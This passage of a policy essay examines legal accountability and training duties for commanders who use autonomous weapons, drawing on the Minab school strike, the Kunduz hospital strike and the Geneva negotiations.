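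The commander also chooses what the weapon does if jamming cuts off communication with it. It may continue if the mission would be lawful without supervision. Otherwise, it must stop attacking. If the weapon has no such setting and no protection against jamming, Miller says the commander should plan as though nobody could supervise it.

The false-match rate therefore determines both the boundary and the need for a human operator. Miller thinks that if the rate were much lower than a person's, the commander might need few controls, and the duty to take precautions might even favour using the weapon. Basing controls on the rate is more practical than an undefined demand for human control, because an inspector could ask a commander for the rate and for the reasoning behind the boundary. But people have no single rate to compare with the weapon's. The Australian trainee officers described earlier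 were right far more often about a man holding a rifle than about one holding an unusual camera, so an army would have to test people and the weapon on the same cases.

Miller's definition also does not settle how much a commander must understand. He quotes Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the US Army on the law of war, who says commanders should start with what the weapon was designed to do and what tests show it does "reliably and consistently". Commanders can learn from tests only what the testers found. Miller expects the complexity of AI to require a substantial national training programme before commanders may use these weapons in combat.

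### What the rules say about training

Directive 3000.09 makes senior officials responsible for planning, carrying out and verifying training. Fifty-four states had endorsed the other main American text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, by September 2024, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024). In Geneva, the GGE on LAWS included two clauses on training in its December 2025 draft. The group's 2023 report had already called for adequate training of operators (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023).

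| Text | Who needs training | What they must learn | How well | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Capabilities, limitations, doctrine and tactics | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Internal Pentagon policy |
| Political Declaration | Anyone who uses a system or approves its use | Capabilities, limitations and how to reduce automation bias | "Sufficiently" | Voluntary |
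| Geneva draft, 2025 | Operators and the chain of command | Instructions, capabilities and limitations in the expected circumstances | Not stated | States "should" do it |
| Geneva report, 2023 | Operators | Not stated | Adequately | Not binding |

The 2023 report calls for training but does not specify its content. The other texts name subjects, but none sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a pass mark. British defence policy is similar. It requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. An army could satisfy any of these texts with a one-hour lecture if it judged that sufficient.

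An exam could make the standard more precise. An examiner might give commanders twenty missions and the drone's test sheet and ask which missions they would refuse. Someone who sent the drone into the snowy farmland on the basis of forty tests would fail. The Political Declaration would extend such an exam to both the operator and the officer who approves the mission, which is sensible because that officer sets the boundary.

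Directive 3000.09 also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with information on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Geneva draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces". A good interface can warn an operator that the drone is outside its tested conditions, but only if someone has recorded those conditions. That warning also comes too late to help a commander who is choosing between a drone and another weapon days before the attack.

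A later Geneva draft weakened the requirement to understand the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that people in the chain of command understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft called for tests in realistic and variable environments and required the functions that select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding was "difficult to ensure", so his revised draft asked instead that it be possible to understand the weapon. A state could meet that requirement with a drone that a specialist could explain, even if none had explained it to the commander.

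Predictability has had similar trouble. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja writes that the Geneva group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He adds that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. West, by contrast, lists predictability, training and discipline as the three things commanders need before they can rely on an AI system and answer for it. Training cannot fully make up for a lack of predictability, because instructors must be able to tell students what the weapon will probably do.

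National legal reviews may be a better place to decide what a course should teach. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions and consider whether it needs its own practical training or rules of engagement. Reviewers could, for example, approve the drone for deserts at once, but for farmland only under commanders who had passed an exam on the mistakes it makes there. Such a condition would be far more specific than anything in the international texts, though the public would probably never see it.

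### What armies teach

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had received training, but it did not cover the mistakes their system was likely to make. That training would still have satisfied a rule that merely required crews to be trained.

Deveraux, who proposes certifying planners and users, wants the US Department of Defense to put one organisation in charge of this training, and suggests the Army's centres for artillery or aviation. Soldiers who completed it would receive an additional skill identifier, a code in their personnel record that the Army uses to find people with a particular qualification. In his view, a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised the judgement needed to launch the weapon, as with other destructive munitions. He also warns against reserving the launch decision for unnecessarily senior officers.

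This would put qualified people close to the decision, which is better than sending a unit a drone with only a manual. But if a certified staff's planning counts as the human judgement that American policy requires, a poor course would weaken that judgement in every attack the staff planned. Outsiders would need the syllabus, the hours and the examination results to judge a course, and Directive 3000.09 does not require the armed services to publish them.

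The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may lead to more specialists. According to Vincent, the memo of 30 November 2026 set a 4 December deadline for sending implementation guidance to the forces and directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. A career field lets soldiers keep doing this work and be promoted in it, so their experience isn't lost at the next posting. It does less for an infantry colonel who orders a drone attack once a month, and Vincent's account of the memo mentions no courses for such officers.

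Some training material deals with the law. UNODA lists a field manual by UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, that sets out realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions about each. UNIDIR ran four workshops with similar scenarios for delegates in Geneva between 31 August and 3 September 2026. Commanders could use the same exercises to practise asking whether an attack would be lawful, but they would still need test results for their own weapon to answer.

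Those results may be missing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing and evaluating it. The American audit described earlier partly supports this concern, because some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Users of such a project might be well trained on the results available at launch but never learn about failures in the field.

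### Updates and unknown limits

Even a diligent army would struggle to fill in the whole test sheet. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and six types of civilian vehicle, for example, make 120 combinations. To be reasonably confident that the false-match rate for a combination is below 1%, the army needs about 300 tests of it without a mistake, because a drone with a true rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Testing every combination would take 36,000 trials, and more if the drone made any mistakes.

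If the developers update the software every three weeks, a commander who attends an annual refresher course could end up about seventeen versions behind. A two-hour briefing on every update would take about 34 hours a year for one type of drone and about 100 hours for three types, which is more time than most commanders could spare.

The army could store sensor recordings of all 36,000 trials, run each new version on them and compare the results with the old version's. It could reject any update that made the results much worse for any combination. Commanders would then need only a short note of important changes, such as "more false matches with buses in rain". The army could also delay updates for several months, but its drones would then adapt more slowly to new camouflage and jamming.

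The Geneva draft of December 2025 covered part of this by calling for states to review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, and to train people "as applicable" throughout the weapon's life. But it did not explicitly require new training after an update. An army could have its lawyers approve a new version while its commanders still relied on test results from the old one.

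A set of recordings contains only conditions that someone thought to record. If nobody has flown the drone over burning oil, its makers cannot tell a commander how it behaves there. Wood defines AI as able to adapt while working with incomplete knowledge, so he expects some unpredictability to remain. He therefore thinks simple lists of dos and don'ts will not be enough in war.

An instructor can still teach commanders the limits of the testing without knowing every way the drone might fail. Commanders can learn to treat burning oil as an untested condition and to choose another weapon, require approval for each strike, or confine the drone to a place without civilians. This requires them to accept "we don't know" as a reason for caution, which is hard when the drone has worked well on the last fifty missions. The training also fails when nobody notices that conditions have changed.

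Dog handlers and pilots have an easier task in some respects. A handler may spend years with one dog, whose temperament changes slowly. A pilot trains for a particular type of aircraft and usually takes further training for a new variant. But pilots of older 737s moved to the Boeing 737 MAX without being taught about new software that could push the nose down. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

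A commander may have drones from several manufacturers and no time to learn each one as a handler would. A specialist who stays with one system could follow its updates and advise the commander, much as a legal adviser does. The commander's course could then concentrate on reading test sheets, questioning the specialist and recognising when to refuse a mission. This seems more realistic than expecting every commander to master every version, but it would work only if the specialist could object without being routinely overruled.

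### When an untrained commander gets it wrong

Suppose a colonel with no training sends the drone over snowy farmland and it destroys three family cars. Miller would investigate the colonel's superiors as well as the colonel. A superior who supplied the drone without teaching its limits may have failed in the duty to train subordinates. The colonel may also be liable, because commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should know are unreliable. If the test sheet was on file and the colonel never asked for it, lack of training would be a poor excuse. If the sheet falsely listed 3,000 successful tests in snow, most of the blame would fall on others.

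This duty to ask partly addresses the worry that armies might test less so that their commanders have less to answer for. A lack of test results is itself important information, and a colonel who finds none would have to justify using the drone without them.

Criminal liability is harder to establish than Miller's account suggests. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. The drone is not a subordinate in this sense and cannot commit a crime, so the colonel's superior is liable under this doctrine only if the colonel or another person committed one. To establish a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove more than carelessness. Military discipline fits better because an army can dismiss or demote an officer for negligence.

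West argues that command responsibility and state responsibility together are enough to preserve accountability. State responsibility fills part of the gap left when no individual is convicted, because the state still answers for violations by its armed forces and may have to compensate the victims' families. That gives the state a reason to train its commanders, though a weaker one if the victims have no practical way to bring a claim.

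Miller also considers a trained commander who takes every reasonable precaution and whose weapon still does something nobody could foresee. He compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The commander has probably broken no law but must report the incident, and the army must investigate and try to prevent the same failure from happening again. In Miller's view, the failure is foreseeable once it has happened.

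That reasoning works better for a bomb than for software that hundreds of drones share. A single fault could cause dozens of wrong strikes in one night, before anyone had reported the first. A later update could introduce a new fault, which would again be unforeseeable the first time it appeared. To prevent repeated accidents, an army would have to record which version each drone was running, ground the others quickly after an unexplained strike, and pass the findings to instructors before the drones flew again.

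In Miller's view, lawful use also requires investigators to be able to work out why the software chose its target. If they cannot, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

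## What commanders must know about the place and people under attack

Investigators may also find that the software worked as it had in tests, but that the commander was wrong about the place. A drone that is fairly safe in an empty valley becomes much more dangerous once the families who live there return. The commander therefore needs current information about who is there, and the law has to specify how much information is enough.

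### Judging a decision by what the commander could know

The Rendulic rule originates in the retreat of General Lothar Rendulic's German army across Finnmark, in northern Norway, in late 1944. He had his troops devastate the region because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing them closely. After the war, an American tribunal tried him with other generals in the Hostages case. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him of the destruction in Finnmark, because he could honestly have thought it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him at the time.

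The modern rule is stricter than this acquittal suggests. The version that Wood quotes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* refers to "information reasonably available at the time of decision", so an honest belief is not enough if a reasonable officer in the same position would have checked it. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and this duty determines what they should have tried to find out. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a commander who doubts whether a school or a house is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not.

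The American military's Law of War Manual sets a looser standard. According to the legal website Lawfare, it requires people using force to distinguish between targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Read alone, that would excuse an officer who had made no effort to gather information. In practice, American forces have often done more before an attack. They watch a place long enough to learn when people come and go, which they call pattern-of-life analysis, and they keep "no-strike" lists of protected sites.

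The information reasonably available to a person depends on where they are fighting. Wood compares infantrymen clearing a trench with aircrew attacking it from above. An infantryman can hear a wounded man scream and look at him before firing, so the law requires him to recognise that the man can no longer fight. The pilot of a fast jet who strafes the trench repeatedly has almost no way to tell whether the first pass left wounded men, so the law does not require the pilot to know. The pilot may therefore lawfully fire on a wounded man whom the infantryman would have to spare.

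For autonomous weapons, Wood expects the standard to depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. A small drone with a good camera may come as close to a wounded man as an infantryman does. But if the drone has no radio link, no person sees the picture, and software cannot know anything in the legal sense. It is therefore sensible to judge the commander by what he or she arranged beforehand. If the drone came with software that recognises raised hands and the commander left it switched off, the commander could not use the fact that nobody saw the hands as an excuse.

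### A survey at eight and a strike at eleven

An infantryman or pilot decides to use force at about the moment of firing, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon decides earlier and somewhere else, and the facts may change before the weapon fires.

Suppose enemy armour is using a valley that villagers fled three days ago. At 08:00 a reconnaissance crew films the valley and sees no civilian vehicles. At 09:00 the commander launches a drone that will hunt armoured vehicles there for up to three hours, with no radio link once it passes the ridge. At 10:00 families begin driving home. At 11:00 the drone mistakes a tractor and trailer for a target and kills the six people on board.

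At 08:00 the commander had to verify the situation as far as was feasible, and an empty road was only part of the evidence needed. The staff also needed to find out why the villagers had left and what might bring them back. They could watch footage from the previous days, listen to local radio or ask whichever aid agency was sheltering the villagers. If farmers had driven back every morning at ten to feed their animals, three days of footage would show a pattern that a film shot at eight would miss.

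A court would look most closely at the commander's decision at 09:00. According to the ICRC (2026), commanders must account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike. The commander therefore needed good grounds to expect few or no civilians in the valley until noon, and the fact that it was empty at eight was not enough. If a routine check would have revealed the farmers' habit, the commander had to end the search before ten or use a weapon that somebody could call off. If the families instead returned because a false rumour of a ceasefire spread at half past nine, the commander may not have broken the law.

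At 10:00 the duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful could apply only if someone noticed the cars. If a patrol reported them, the commander had to do whatever was still feasible, such as blocking the road, broadcasting a warning or having the drone shot down. If nobody was watching, the reason matters because Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A staff that had left a spare observation drone on the ground would struggle to show that it had taken such care.

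No person decided anything at 11:00. The six deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful, because a court would still ask what the commander should have expected at 9:00. If the drone had kept its link, an operator might have seen the people on the trailer, and the court would have judged that operator on what was visible at 11:00. Without a link, the court would instead judge the decision made two hours earlier, when the commander knew less.

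The weapon's running time is also a misleading measure of risk, because it leaves out how old the information already was at launch. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any given hour that families will return. The chance that they have returned is about 27% by 11:00, three hours after the survey, and 34% by noon. If the commander had launched straight after the survey and stopped the search within half an hour, the chance would have been about 5%. A time limit would protect civilians better if it ran from the last reliable look at the place rather than from the launch.

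### Does the standard reward ignorance?

It may seem perverse that the pilot can lawfully do what the infantryman cannot. A commander fifty kilometres away with no link to the drone sees even less than the pilot. The rule could therefore encourage armies to choose weapons that show their officers less, just as it could encourage them to do less testing.

The duty to verify answers much of this objection. Ignorance is an excuse only if no feasible effort would have uncovered the facts, so the commander in the valley cannot plead that nobody watched the earlier film. The duty also covers the choice of weapon. If the commander had a drone with a working link and could have used it with equal military effect, the drone operator's better view was a reason to choose it. Similarly, the lower standard for the pilot should apply only after someone has justified sending a jet instead of infantry.

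The rule against indiscriminate attacks also restricts commanders more when they know less, as does the Geneva draft's ban on uses whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. A commander with no survey and no other information about who was in the valley could not lawfully launch the drone.

These replies work well against an officer who avoids finding out, but less well against an army that gives its officers little means of finding out, because what is feasible depends on the people and equipment available. If the defence ministry has bought no observation drones and disbanded the staff who compared target lists with current maps, a colonel may truthfully say that no further check was possible. The colonel would still have to hold back in case of doubt, but an outdated record may not raise any, because it can look just like a current one.

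The state can be responsible for organisational failures that no single officer caused. According to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, more frequent algorithmic targeting errors would make it harder to call any one of them "reasonable", and deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply an indirect intent to attack civilians. That argument may deter an army that has already made and counted many mistakes, but it does not protect the victims of the early ones.

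### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and at least 14 teachers. The people who chose the location relied on a record that had been wrong for years. This was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen, but a commander activating an autonomous weapon could also rely on a faulty record.

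The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

#### How old the information was

The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. In satellite pictures from 2013 the school building and the base formed one compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. By 2018 brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings were visible by satellite. The school had its own website, and the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*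 ("How the 'kill chain' chose a school as a military target") says the school was also on Google Maps.

The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026, about a decade after the fence went up. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But pictures from 2018 already showed the playground, so the staff may have used older ones or failed to recognise what they were looking at.

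#### Who checked it

At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main database. The databases also contained more general warnings that some records of Iranian targets were outdated and needed review, according to a CNN report that Straight Arrow News summarises. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes regardless. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

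The commanders were in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even so, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in such a strike. If they all trust the same record, another reviewer helps only by checking a different source, such as a new satellite picture.

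A limit on place would have had the same weakness, because a commander who confined an autonomous weapon to the naval compound as the database described it would have put the school inside the boundary. A drone with a camera might have done better than the Tomahawks, but only if someone had thought to design its software to recognise children or a playground and hold fire.

#### Whether AI played a part

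American officials confirmed that analysts used AI in the wider operation to process intelligence and identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). This does not show that AI selected the school, and Bloomberg did not report that it had. Officials told Bloomberg that the site, with its outdated classification, went into the Maven decision-support system along with other potential targets and later emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

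The same officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for such flaws. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

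Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but turned it into a strike faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible, but the software's effect is hard to separate from that of the order to attack so many targets so soon. Staff could have used the hours that Maven saved to check the targets. Officials may also find it easier to blame software than to blame commanders who disregarded a warning.

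Völkerrechtsblog concludes that when armies use AI in targeting, the duty to verify must extend to the system's accuracy and reliability. Verifying the system would not have been enough at Minab if Maven accurately processed a false record. Someone also had to be responsible for checking whether the record was still true.

#### What the law makes of the mistake

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It also found that the missiles were aimed at the school and had not strayed from the naval buildings next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes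 in Iran strikes*). The report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejected it.

The mission's account of the intelligence differs somewhat from Bloomberg's. The mission found that the Americans had relied on information suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander would have seemed more credible to someone who thought the building was a naval facility.

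Lawyers disagree about how to classify a mistake like this. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) thought the strike appeared to breach the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, but would amount to the war crime of attacking them only if someone had intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. The UN mission named a different crime, launching an indiscriminate attack, and based its finding on recklessness. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, those warnings support the mission's position on awareness of risk, though a general warning about old records is weaker evidence than a warning about this particular building.

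*Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes an analysis in which Orenstein points instead to Article 92 of the American military's criminal code. Under that article, prosecutors would have to prove only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Article 92 fits the reported failures better, because nobody has produced evidence that the planners knew children were in the building.

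The Rendulic rule would probably not excuse the planning staff as a whole. The school's website and the satellite pictures were reasonably available, and the war began on a date that the US government helped to choose. An individual officer who received the target late, with nothing to suggest a problem, would have a better defence, as would the crew that launched the missiles. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) quotes its Washington director, Sarah Yager, as saying that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

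### What keeps information from commanders

The planners at Minab were dealing with a fixed building and had about ten years to notice the change, while the commander in the valley had an hour. An enemy may also be trying to keep the commander from learning anything.

Jamming can cut off an observation drone as easily as an armed one, leaving the commander with only the footage from eight o'clock. The ICRC adds that hacking, false signals and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Because armies now expect jamming, as both sides do in Ukraine, a commander can seldom treat a lost link as unforeseeable.

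Information held within an army can also fail to reach the person who needs it, like the analyst's note of 2019. Secrecy makes this more likely. Suppose an ally's intelligence service learns from an informant that families are sheltering in a factory. It may withhold the report to protect the informant. A commander who then strikes the factory could not reasonably have known about the families, but the strike still kills them. The ally could reduce this risk by passing on only the coordinates and asking that they not be struck, since the commander does not need to know the source.

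#### Lists of protected sites

No-strike lists allow this kind of sharing, but they protect a place only if the attackers have them. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity had given American forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on their no-strike list. But the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a fault on the aircraft then disrupted their communications. They mistook the hospital for the building they were looking for and fired on it.

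An autonomous weapon with the list in its software would always carry it, but the list would be only as current as its last update. A school that the army's database records as a naval facility is unlikely to be on it. A list of fixed sites also cannot protect a family on the road, so it would not have helped the commander in the valley.

#### The staff who look for civilians

After a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified, the Pentagon built up specialist staff to find such gaps. They map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. About 200 people once did this work, around 30 of them at a dedicated centre, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News.

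Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these teams by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few of the posts. Officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required.

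If comparing one target with a recent satellite picture and a public map took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Before the cuts, the team of ten could have finished in a little over two eight-hour days, whereas the one remaining member would have needed about 21. Even a quick look at a recent picture would probably have raised questions about the school, given the football pitch and the painted walls, although the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a review would have done so.

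Other commanders could learn from the inquiry into what went wrong, but they may have to wait for its report. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December, there was still no public sign of it. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.
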